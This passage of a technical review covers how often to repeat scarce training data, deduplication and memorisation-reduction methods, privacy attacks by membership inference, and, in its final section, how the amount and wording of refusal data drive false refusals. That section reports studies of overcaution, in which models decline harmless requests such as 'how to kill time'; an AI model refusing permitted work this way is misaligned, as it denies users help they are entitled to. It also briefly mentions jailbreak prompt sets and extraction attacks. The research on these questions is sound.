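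These counts are far above the five or six that Li and colleagues found for mathematics, but the experiments had different aims. Zuo and colleagues kept training for as long as it helped, so another pass did not replace other text, and they measured correct answers instead of loss.

The evidence that spacing itself has an effect is weak. Lengthening the cycle from 0.85 to 0.95 billion tokens increased the interval by only 12%, yet the peak came four times later. The change also raised the share of web text from 6% to 16%, which seems a more likely cause. Models trained on the mathematics problems alone did much worse than those with 6% web text, although the intervals were almost equal. The study covers one small model and one domain, and the team has not yet built a scheduler that adjusts the spacing during training.

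### Choosing a repeat count from a small run

Formulas fitted to earlier runs can narrow the search for a good repeat count but are not accurate enough to replace it. Sedova and colleagues calculated how many training tokens a developer would waste by relying on their formula instead of the best mixture found by trial. The median waste was 26%, compared with 88% for a formula that treats repeated tokens as if they were new.

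A small trial model, called a proxy, is more reliable if it matches the planned run in the ways that affect repetition. The procedure below combines the methods of Li and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, though neither team tested the combination. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 960 billion tokens (120 per parameter) and has 24 billion tokens of medical text, a fortieth of the total.

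1. Remove duplicates from the medical text, since hidden copies (including semantic duplicates) would make the true repeat count higher than the planned one. Set aside some medical and some general text for testing.

2. Divide the model, the token budget and the medical text by the same number. Dividing by 16 gives a proxy with 500 million parameters, 60 billion training tokens and 1.5 billion tokens of medical text. The number of tokens per parameter stays at 120, and any given repeat count produces the same share of medical text as in the full run.

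3. Train one proxy for each repeat count from 1 to 7, and fill the rest of each run with new web text. The medical share then ranges from 2.5% to 17.5%. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so each proxy costs 1/256 as much as the full run, and all seven together cost about 2.7%.

4. Use the learning-rate schedule planned for the full run. The learning rate is the size of the steps in gradient descent, and developers usually reduce it during training. Li and colleagues found that the earlier this reduction began, the fewer repeats a model could take. Their own best counts come from runs with a constant learning rate, so they may be too high for a run that reduces it early.

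5. Compare the losses on the medical test text. Suppose they are 1.842 for three repeats, 1.836 for four and 1.838 for five. The quadratic curve through these points is lowest at 4.25, so the developer would choose four, provided the loss on general text is also acceptable.

6. Use the same count in the full run. Four passes over 24 billion tokens come to 96 billion, or 10% of the training text. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, Li and colleagues found that the best count rose slightly with model size, so four should be a cautious choice.

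Getting the number of repetitions roughly right matters more than finding the exact best number. When Wang and Kanamori trained a 200-million-parameter model on PubMed text, every repetition count they tried from 9 to 12 gave a loss within 0.02 of the lowest.

If the full run will have fewer tokens per parameter than the proxy, its best repeat count will probably be lower than the proxy's. To handle such cases, Wang and Kanamori trained models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters at the same seven repeat counts and recorded how far each count's loss was above the lowest loss. They extrapolated this gap to the target size for each count, then kept the three counts with the smallest predicted gaps. For both PubMed and the court decisions, these three included the best of the seven counts at 200 million and at 520 million parameters.

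Predicting a single best repetition count was riskier than keeping three candidates. A simple formula fitted to the small models predicted 4 repetitions for PubMed at 520 million parameters, but the loss at 4 was 1.4 higher than at the true best of 8. However, keeping three candidates means training the full-size model three times, which developers can rarely afford for their largest model.

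## Removing duplicates and limiting memorisation

If a set of medical articles contains ten copies of each article, a developer who plans four passes over the set will show the model each article forty times. Finding the copies is difficult because a corpus of 100 million documents has about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, too many for software to compare. The standard methods use shortcuts to avoid most of these comparisons, and each shortcut misses certain kinds of copies.

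### Exact substrings

Comparing fingerprints of whole documents cannot find a paragraph that two different articles share. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, describe a method that finds such passages with a suffix array:

1. Join all the documents into one long sequence.
2. List its suffixes, which are the stretches of text from each position to the end. For the word "banana", they are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a".
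3. Sort them alphabetically, which gives "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The array stores only their starting positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.
4. Compare neighbours in the sorted list. Suffixes that begin with the same text always end up next to each other. Here "ana" and "anana" share three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word.
5. If two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, delete the shared passage from one of the documents.

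Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. Lee and colleagues checked matches of 25 tokens by hand and found no false positives, then set their threshold for duplicates at 50 tokens to be safe.

Building the array for the 350-gigabyte C4 corpus took about 1,000 processor-hours, or less than 12 hours on one large machine, and the array filled 1.5 terabytes. The method catches footers, quotations and copied paragraphs in otherwise different documents. It misses pages made from a template if the changed details leave no run of 50 tokens intact, as on a travel site that changes only the cities and dates.

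### Near duplicates

MinHash finds documents that are similar as a whole. The software splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and treats it as a set of these runs. The Jaccard similarity of two documents A and B is the share of all their runs that occur in both:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A hash function gives every run a pseudo-random number, and the software keeps the smallest number for each document. Every run in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two minimums match only if that run is in both documents, so the probability of a match equals J. With many hash functions, a short list of minimums can therefore represent a long document.

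Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hash functions, divided into 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if all 20 minimums agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The chance that two documents share at least one identical group of hashes is 99.5% for a similarity of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 1.6% for 0.6. The software looks up documents with identical groups and checks only those pairs in full. Running this on C4 used 41.5 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of the energy used to train one of the team's larger models.

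The usual similarity threshold of 0.8 can miss short pages that differ in only a few words. If two 100-word pages differ in three well-separated words, each changed word alters five of the five-word runs, so the pages share 81 runs out of 111 and have a similarity of 0.73. With ten changed words, the similarity is 0.32. Yet Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence with a tenth of its tokens replaced still contributed more than half as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

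Lee and colleagues applied both methods to four data sets:

| Data set | Documents with a near duplicate | Tokens in a repeated 50-token passage |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single news sentences) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

Most LM1B sentences are shorter than 50 tokens, so the substring method cannot detect even exact copies of them.

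### Effects on copying and prediction

Lee and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models for two passes over either the original C4 or one of two deduplicated versions. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. In the output of the model trained on the original C4, 1.57% of the tokens belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 0.26% after near-duplicate removal and 0.17% after exact-substring removal. The models trained on deduplicated data still copied more often when prompted with a page that had duplicates in the original corpus than with a unique one, which suggests that both methods had missed some duplicates.

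Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text. On Wikipedia, removing repeated substrings lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by almost 3 points. The deduplicated models did worse only on held-out pages with near duplicates in the original training data, which gave the original model an unfair advantage.

Such overlap can distort model comparisons, and a developer who leaves it in place may choose the model that memorises most. In RealNews, 14.4% of the held-out articles had a near duplicate in the training set. Transformer-XL, an older model, had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out sentences with near duplicates in its training data and 23.6 on the others.

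### Privacy

An attacker can look for private data by generating a lot of text from a model, then using membership inference to estimate which passages were in the training data. One test compares the model's loss on a passage with how well ordinary compression software can shrink it. A low loss on text that is hard to compress suggests memorisation.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied this attack on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one, whereas a proportional increase would have been tenfold. The steep rise makes sense because a model reproduces a passage only if it gets every token right. The main test used passages of 100 characters, or around 25 tokens, so raising each token's probability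 by about a third is enough to make the whole passage 1,000 times as likely.

The team also tested two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on data with exact-substring duplicates removed generated about 20 times less copied text. Two of the three membership tests were also less accurate on it, but the third, which uses a second language model for comparison, worked almost as well as before. Deduplication therefore makes a model much less likely to generate private text, but does less to stop an attacker from recognising that text when it appears.

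Deduplication also does little to protect a secret that occurs only once. These models rarely reproduced text that appeared only once, but they were small, and larger models need fewer copies to memorise a passage. Lee and colleagues stress that developers should never train on bank passwords or medical records, even after deduplication.

### How many copies to keep

Once software has found the copies, it usually keeps one, but it may keep more depending on how the developer stored the corpus. Wang and colleagues point out that building a single suffix array for a modern corpus takes too many computing resources, so developers split the corpus into parts called shards and deduplicate each one separately. The software never compares copies in different shards, so more than one can remain.

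Suppose a passage has C copies scattered at random over N shards, and the software deletes it from any shard that holds more than one. A copy survives if none of the others lands in its shard, which has probability

(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With about 33 shards, 97% of the copies survive when a passage has two copies, but only 5% survive when it has 100. Wang and colleagues consider this pattern sensible because the most frequent passages are mostly boilerplate, but they want developers to choose it deliberately.

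Their software splits documents at line breaks and sentence ends, joins very short pieces together, and replaces numbers with a placeholder so that pages with different prices or dates still match. It then counts each piece across the whole corpus. For a piece with C copies and a length of L characters, the number to keep is

T = 1 + [C(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1) − 1] × max(0, 1 − L/512)

rounded up. N no longer refers to real shards and simply controls how strict the rule is. With the team's setting of 33.3, the formula gives these results:

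| Copies in the corpus | Kept if 128 characters long | Kept if 384 characters long | Kept if 512 or longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 33 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The software treats long repeats more strictly because they are more likely to be templates or direct copies, while people often write the same short phrase independently. It deletes text only in runs of at least 100 characters, to avoid leaving small gaps in documents. It misses repeats that cross the boundaries between pieces of text or make up only part of a piece.

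Wang and colleagues tested the rule on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters on each version and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks:

| Treatment | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| Same, then one copy of each piece kept | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
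| Same, then suffix arrays in shards | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| Same, then the frequency and length rule | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

The lead of 0.11 points over suffix arrays is too small to show that the new rule is better. The design also makes it hard to tell how much harm repetition does, because each model trained on 295 billion tokens, less than 5% of the original corpus. If the team drew those tokens at random, a page with ten copies would appear less than once on average, so a model trained on the untreated corpus would have seen little repetition. The scores may mostly reflect which kinds of text each treatment left in.

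The gain was larger on a corpus of 562 billion tokens from web pages containing code, where training covered more than half of the text. The rule raised the average score on five benchmarks from 38.0 to 41.4. However, the only comparison on this corpus was with no deduplication, so simpler methods might have done as well.

### Semantic duplicates

Two advertisements can describe the same sports shoes in entirely different words, to take an example from *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025). Neither suffix arrays nor MinHash would match them. The best-known method for finding such pairs is SemDeDup, which *ManufactuBERT* (2025) applies after a MinHash pass in three steps:

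1. A small neural network turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software splits long documents into chunks and averages the embeddings.
2. A clustering algorithm groups documents with similar embeddings.
3. Within each cluster, the software removes documents that are closer to another document than a set threshold. Closeness usually means cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction.

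Clustering makes the search practical. If 100 million documents fall into 11,000 equal clusters, the number of pairs to compare drops from 5 × 10¹⁵ to about 4.5 × 10¹¹. But the network has to process every document, and the search misses duplicates that end up in different clusters.

Results have been mixed. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that semantic deduplication of about 100 million documents made the trained model worse, and suggests that the choice of embedding network may matter a lot. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a web corpus in which some clusters still contained hundreds of thousands of documents after near duplicates were removed, with up to 99.96% of a cluster redundant. It reports that a fixed similarity threshold such as 0.95 removed too many useful documents near the boundary, so it uses a weighted vote for pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.

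### Why no fixed definition of a duplicate is enough

How redundant a document is depends on the model, so even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough to decide which documents to remove. A French translation of an English page may teach a weak model a good deal about French. In a stronger model, the two pages have more similar gradients, so the translation would add less to what the model had already learned from the English page.

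Kazdan and colleagues give the effective number of documents as n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K), where n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct contents and ρ is the gradient similarity. If 100 million documents cover 50 million distinct contents, they are equivalent to about 83 million independent documents at ρ = 0.1. For a stronger model with ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to 50 million, which is two fifths fewer. Adding another 100 million documents on the same contents would raise the total to 143 million in the first case but only 67 million in the second.

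Larger corpora contain disproportionately many semantic duplicates, so a developer who tests a deduplication threshold on a million documents will underestimate the semantic repetition in the full corpus.

Developers cannot count K directly, but Kazdan and colleagues show how to estimate it. They take N documents from the training data and calculate M, the average similarity of each document to its nearest neighbour. If m₀ is the average expected without duplicates and m₁ is the typical similarity of duplicates, the share of documents with a duplicate in the sample is about

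q = (M − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

and the number of distinct contents is about

K = (N − 1) / (−ln(1 − q))

Suppose a sample of 1 million documents has an average of 0.72, with m₀ = 0.70 and m₁ = 0.95. Then q is 0.08 and K is about 12 million.

In small training runs, loss predictions based on this estimate were off by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.77% when the team used the true K. But the duplicates in those runs were exact copies, for which m₁ is 1. For translations and paraphrases, developers would have to measure m₁ on known pairs. The method is also untested in models large enough to treat such pairs as duplicates.

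### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Some methods leave the copies in the data and make them harder to memorise. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proposes the goldfish loss, which excludes an average of one token in every k from the training loss. The model still receives those tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each excluded token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

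The method uses a hash of the 13 preceding tokens to decide whether to skip a token, so it skips the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If the skipped tokens varied between copies, the model would eventually train on all of them.

Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect on a passage of 256 tokens. If a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999, it recites the passage 77% of the time. If it has to guess every third token and succeeds 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 1%. But it would still recite a 16-token passage about 75% of the time, so short items such as phone numbers get much less protection than long passages.

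In an extreme test, Llama 2 7B was trained for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. With the normal loss, it memorised 84 of them word for word. With the goldfish loss and k = 4, it memorised none, although the word sequences its output shared with the originals, allowing for gaps, were still about twice as long as those from a model not trained on the articles. In a more realistic run, a model with 1.1 billion parameters was trained on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k = 3 or 4, its continuations overlapped with the original passages about as much as those of a model trained without them.

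Later tests used larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that after 128 exposures to a set of books, a standard 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, with overlap scores above 0.95 out of 1. With the goldfish loss, which skipped only 2% of tokens in training, scores stayed below 0.4 and benchmark results were similar to the standard model's. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters were trained further on Wikipedia, and the goldfish loss kept exact recitation close to the level for unseen text. Memorisation still rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already learned the skipped tokens in pretraining.

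The main drawback is extra training. At k = 4, a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Membership inference also still works. With the compression test, an attacker could identify more than 60% of the training passages while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of unseen ones.

The method is also weaker against near duplicates. If two versions of a passage differ by one word, the hash differs for the next 13 tokens, and the model may train on tokens in one version that it skipped in the other. At k = 4, a token in that stretch has a one-in-four chance of being skipped in a given version but only a one-in-sixteen chance of being skipped in both. Since near duplicates often outnumber exact copies, the method works best after deduplication, not as a replacement for it.

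### Memorisation sinks

Another approach lets the model memorise repeated documents in neurons that developers can later remove. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first showed why memorised text is hard to remove from an ordinary model. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories that it saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times. They then looked for the neurons that stored the repeated stories and switched them off. This either left much of the memorisation in place or made the model worse at predicting new stories. Memorised random strings of tokens were easier to remove, so memorised natural text seems to share more neurons with general language ability.

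The team then tried training the memorisation neurons only on repeated stories and the general neurons only on the other stories. The general neurons learned more slowly because they missed the useful content of the repeated stories. They also came to depend on the memorisation neurons, so removing those neurons still harmed the model.

Memorisation sinks avoid both problems. In the small model, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer (a part of the transformer that stores much of its knowledge) were active for every story. The other 30% formed a pool, and each story activated the same subset of that pool every time it appeared. After training, the researchers removed the whole pool.

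The method relies on forgetting. Each new document partly overwrites what the shared neurons have memorised about earlier ones, while training keeps strengthening patterns common to many documents. Neurons in the pool are active less often, so they retain details of the documents assigned to them. When a story is repeated, those neurons already predict it well, so the loss is low and training does little to make the shared neurons memorise it again.

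Without the pool, the small model predicted new stories about as well as a standard model. Its loss on the repeated stories was about two thirds that of a model that had not memorised them, compared with close to zero for the standard model.

The team also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens, mostly web text with a small set of repeated stories. Removing the pool at least halved the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models then predicted new stories at least as well as a model that had seen each story only once, so the method kept at least part of the benefit of repeating scarce data.

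But half the gap remained, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories. The method also reduced general ability more in smaller models. It has to recognise copies to activate the same neurons each time. It still worked when 10% of repeats activated the wrong neurons, but did not work well when 50% did. In the larger experiments, the choice of neurons depended on a hash of the whole document, so a copy with one changed word would count as new. Developers would therefore need to find near duplicates first.

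### Copies as a sign of quality

A common objection to deduplication is that people copy text because they find it useful, so removing the copies discards information about quality. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Using the same method of finding duplicates, they got a lower average score when they kept one copy of every piece of text than when they used a rule that kept more copies. They note that the developers of FineWeb also got worse results when they kept only one copy of each line across the whole corpus. But neither result shows that copying indicates quality, because deleting a line from every document but one leaves gaps in the others, and those gaps alone could explain the lower scores.

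Very high duplicate counts are clearly a poor sign of quality. The largest group of near duplicates that Lee and colleagues found in C4 had 250,933 pages, and one badly written sentence about wedding designs occurred more than 61,000 times. Moderate counts may be more informative, but developers can turn them into sampling weights instead of training on every copy, as was done for the European Portuguese corpus.

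Deduplication can also remove useful text. Lee and colleagues mention that notices crediting an author often recur across documents, so deleting repeated passages could leave the content without its attribution. They also point out that some tasks, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up, depend on memorisation.

A model should lose little factual knowledge when exact copies are removed from its training data, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied wordings of a fact, rather than exact repeats, make a model able to use it. Semantic deduplication also removes the reworded versions, which may partly explain why it made the model in *DataComp-LM* worse.

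## How the amount and wording of refusal data change false refusals

Deduplication software is of little use for refusal data, because the prompts all differ and developers want the responses to be similar. Developers can instead choose how many refusals to include and how to word them. Both choices affect how often a model declines harmless requests, and the wording can matter more than the amount.

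### How researchers measure false refusals

False refusals are rare on everyday requests, so researchers test for them with sets of borderline prompts, such as XSTest. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used an early version with 50 harmless prompts of five types. Three types contain words with a second meaning ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time") or harmless targets (weeds in a garden). The other two are questions about discrimination in which either the group or the discrimination is nonsense, such as why black olives are weaker than men. The full version has 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, according to *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024).

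OKTest is another set of borderline prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim combine its 300 prompts with the harmless part of XSTest. Typical borderline questions in their study are how to blow up a balloon and how to shoot a goal in football.

OR-Bench generated its prompts automatically. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham applied the same method to 1,000 harmful prompts. They extracted the dangerous words and used a language model to write 3,335 harmless prompts around them.

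The measured rate of false refusals depends on what counts as a refusal, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Llama 2* (2023) does not count a refusal as false if the model cannot do what the user asked, such as join a video call. Evasive answers are harder to classify. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model replied that it had no physical abilities and then offered some tips. Kim and Kim count this as a refusal, along with any response that includes a disclaimer or an ethical warning. They had a language model judge the same XSTest responses by this strict standard and by a more lenient one, which gave false refusal rates of 29% and 19%. Human annotators put the rate at 26%.

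Researchers also have to test models on harmful prompts, because a model that answers every prompt has no false refusals. Kim and Kim tested the chat version of Mistral 7B, which answered 96% of the harmless XSTest prompts. It also complied with 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports the opposite failure. Training one model on refusals of harmful political prompts cut its unsafe behaviour from 26% to 0.1% but raised its false refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

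Combining the two rates in a single score can be misleading. A common choice is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where R is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, and P is the share of its answers that go to harmless prompts. Kim and Kim used 550 harmless and roughly 600 harmful prompts. A model that answered all of them would have R = 1, P = 0.48 and an F1 of about 0.65. One of their safety-tuned models, which declined 98% of the harmful prompts and answered 40% of the harmless ones, scored only 0.56. It is safer to report the two rates separately.

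### How common refusals are in public training data

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the examples in public tuning datasets are refusals. The closest attempt is by von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, who collected about 8,600 refusals from six public sources. They started with a few known refusals, searched for examples with similar embeddings, and used a language model to check the results. Because they stopped after a fixed number of rounds, their counts are minimums:

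| Source | Refusals found |
|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | 1,315 |
| Natural Instructions | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT (English) | 884 |
| Alpaca | 120 |
| Dolly | 27 |

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about a million chatbot conversations and Dolly about 15,000 examples, so the counted refusals make up at least 0.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M and at least 0.2% of Dolly. The counts include refusals unrelated to safety, such as a text-only model declining to draw a picture, but exclude responses that evade a request without openly declining it.

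Refusals can also enter a model's training without the developer adding any. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, inherit some of ChatGPT's refusals. Von Recum and colleagues say that the builders of some public datasets remove refusals so that models trained on the data will refuse less than commercial ones.

Datasets built for safety tuning can consist mostly of refusals. In the set that Bianchi and colleagues built, Kim and Kim counted 1,922 of 2,163 responses that open with a refusal and then explain it. A tuned model's false refusal rate therefore depends heavily on how much of such a set the developer mixes into the training data.

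### Early experiments with the amount of safety data

Bianchi and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on this question. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful responses. They used GPT-3.5 to turn these into instructions and to write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on the combined data.

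Without safety examples, one of the models gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made the responses much less harmful. With 2,000 examples (9%), the model treated more than half of the 50 harmless XSTest prompts as if they were unsafe. With so few prompts, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points, but the rate of these mistakes rose with the amount of safety data.

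General benchmarks did not reveal the false refusals. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions was 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000 of them, and scores on open-ended instructions did not fall.

Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were also more likely to comply with harmful instructions than models trained to refuse instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." Refusal training can therefore fail to carry over to harmful prompts phrased in a different form, even though it can also cause false refusals of safe prompts.

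*Llama 2* describes a similar experiment on a much larger scale. Meta's developers trained every model on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful responses, plus 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Average safety scores improved a great deal as the amount of safety data increased, while average helpfulness scores stayed the same. The developers had to talk to the models to notice that those trained on more safety data answered some questions more cautiously.

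They then measured false refusals on their ordinary helpfulness prompts and on 210 borderline prompts, including one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of sweet. The rate rose with the amount of safety data on both sets. With all the safety data, it was only about 0.05% on the ordinary prompts, or one in 2,000. It was much higher on the borderline prompts, and words such as "bomb" sometimes led the model to decline harmless requests.

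At the largest amounts, safety data made up 9% of the mixture in one experiment and 10% in the other. The false refusal rates of more than half and 0.05% are still compatible, because the first was measured on prompts chosen to be difficult and the second on prompts that rarely are. Users with many borderline requests, such as a nurse who asks about lethal doses or a programmer who asks about killing processes, will get many more false refusals than the average suggests.

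A very small share of refusals in the training data can greatly raise a model's refusal rate on the questions they target. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes adding about 2,000 refusals to some 200,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. This 1% share raised the model's refusal rate on temporal questions, one of the kinds it was meant to decline, from 12% to 67%. Adding the same number to about 60,000 examples for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, gave a rate of only 22%. Refusals made up about three times as large a share of that data, so the effect of a given share depends on the training method.

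### Bare refusals and explanations

The early experiments varied the amount of safety data but not the wording of the refusals. Kim and Kim varied both. They fine-tuned four pretrained models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts from the set by Bianchi and colleagues. A language model rewrote the responses to the harmful prompts in several versions, so the requests stayed the same and only the responses differed.

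One version contained only a refusal, such as an apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Another contained only an explanation. For a request about making counterfeit money, the response would be that counterfeiting is illegal and can lead to severe penalties, without openly declining. A third had the refusal followed by the explanation, as in most of the original data.

Kim and Kim then repeated the experiment with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 harmful prompts. With bare refusals, Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on 256 examples, 32% after 512, 24% after 1,024 and 16% after 2,048. With explanations alone, the figures were 71%, 75%, 71% and 70%. The table gives the results for all four models on XSTest and OKTest combined, for the smallest and largest amounts:

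| Harmless prompts answered, with 256 → 2,048 safety examples | Bare refusal | Refusal, then explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% → 18% | 40% → 34% | 65% → 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 43% | 52% → 48% | 76% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 39% | 48% → 43% | 68% → 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42% → 19% | 47% → 37% | 71% → 56% |

Explanations alone gave the fewest false refusals in every model and at every amount. But as the number of explanations grew, three of the four models became 9 to 15 points less likely to answer harmless prompts, while Llama's result stayed stable. A developer who removes every refusal sentence can still make a model overcautious by adding too many safety examples.

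The extra refusals also reduced compliance with harmful requests only slightly. Models trained with 256 bare refusals complied with at most 5% of the requests in either set, and those trained with 2,048 complied with at most 1%.

Models trained on explanations alone were slightly less safe in some runs than models trained on bare refusals. With 512 training examples, Mistral and Gemma complied with 12% and 11% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts after training on explanations, compared with 2% and 0% after training on bare refusals. With 2,048 examples, the gap narrowed to 3 or 4 points. On four sets of harder prompts, many of them jailbreaks, Llama complied with 20% after training on explanations alone, 21% after refusals with explanations and 25% after bare refusals. Training on explanations, with or without a refusal, therefore seems to protect against disguised requests at least as well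 as training on bare refusals.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the mixture. The number of ordinary instructions stayed at 1,024, so the share of safety examples rose from 20% to 67%, far higher than in the earlier experiments. Each model also made ten passes over the data. Adding 2,048 refusals to a million ordinary examples could have a much smaller effect.

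### The position of the refusal and the content of the explanation

Moving the refusal sentence was enough to change the results. The table compares the versions in two of the models, again with 256 safety examples:

| Response to harmful prompts in training | Harmless prompts answered by Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless prompts answered by Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then explanation | 40% | 52% |
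| Refusal in the middle of the explanation | 55% | 57% |
| Explanation, then refusal | 56% | 60% |
| Bare refusal | 46% | 55% |
| Explanation only | 65% | 76% |
| Explanation in generic terms | 63% | 75% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 75% | 84% |

The usual format, which puts the refusal at the start, had the worst result in both models. This is consistent with the opening influencing the rest of the response.

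The best results came from explanations that name the requested act. If the explanation is that counterfeiting money is illegal, the model has to use the content of the request to predict the response, whereas a generic explanation that "this kind of behavior" is illegal would suit almost any harmful prompt. Training on the specific explanations made the model slightly less safe. Mistral complied with 8% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts after this training, and with none after training on the usual format.

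Kim and Kim also tested several other possible causes of the differences. Explanations cut down to one sentence, about as long as a bare refusal, worked roughly as well as full ones, so length is not the cause. In larger models (versions of Llama and Qwen with 70 and 72 billion parameters), explanations alone again led to far fewer false refusals. Prompting the models to think step by step did not close the gap.

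The format can have this effect even without training. The researchers put five example exchanges, two of them about safety, in the prompt of a pretrained Llama model. The model answered 81% of the harmless XSTest prompts when the safety examples contained only explanations, and 52% when they also contained refusals.

Further tests on Llama suggest that much of the harm comes from repeating a stock opening. Replacing the usual refusals with 15 different wordings, while keeping the explanations, raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 40% to 55%. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation lowered the share from 65% to 45%. The phrase is not a refusal, but it came before every safety explanation in this training data, so the model could learn to produce the two together.

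A stock refusal can also become linked to particular words. Kim and Kim trained five more models on explanations, adding a refusal sentence only where the harmful prompt contained one chosen word (about 51 of the 256 prompts). With "shoot" as the word, the share of harmless prompts about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. For "steal" it fell from 64% to 52%, and for "drug" from 80% to 70%.

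The fall was larger for "money", from 60% to 36% of prompts answered, but the share of money prompts answered also fell to 42% in the four models trained with other words. The choice of word therefore accounts for only about 6 points of the fall, or three of the 50 test prompts. For "kill" the fall was also 6 points. The effects are all in the same direction, but some are small enough to be chance.

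Kim and Kim's judge may also exaggerate the difference between the formats. It counts any response with a disclaimer as a refusal, even if the model goes on to help, and a model trained to open with an apology may give more of these mixed responses. The researchers compared the judge with human annotators only on responses from a model trained on explanations. A second judge, GPT-5.1, gave similar results, but it used the same standard.

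### False refusals without refusal examples

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham present evidence that refusals in the training data are not the cause of false refusals at all. They fine-tuned four models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 1,000 harmful prompts with harmful responses, and trained the models to avoid those responses. Their main method uses a vector e(w) of length 1 to represent the meaning of each token w. If yₜ is the token at position t of a harmful response and Q(w) is the probability the model gives to token w at that position, the loss is

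L = L_ordinary − λ × Σₜ ‖e(yₜ) − Σ_w Q(w) e(w)‖²

The first term is the usual loss on the ordinary instructions. The second measures the distance between the harmful token and the average meaning of the model's predictions. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss increases this distance, and λ sets the weight of this term. The model learns what to avoid without seeing example refusals.

This worked well as safety training. Trained with only 100 harmful examples, Llama 7B gave 5 harmful responses to 518 test prompts. A model trained on 100 safe responses, following the method of Bianchi and colleagues, gave 80.

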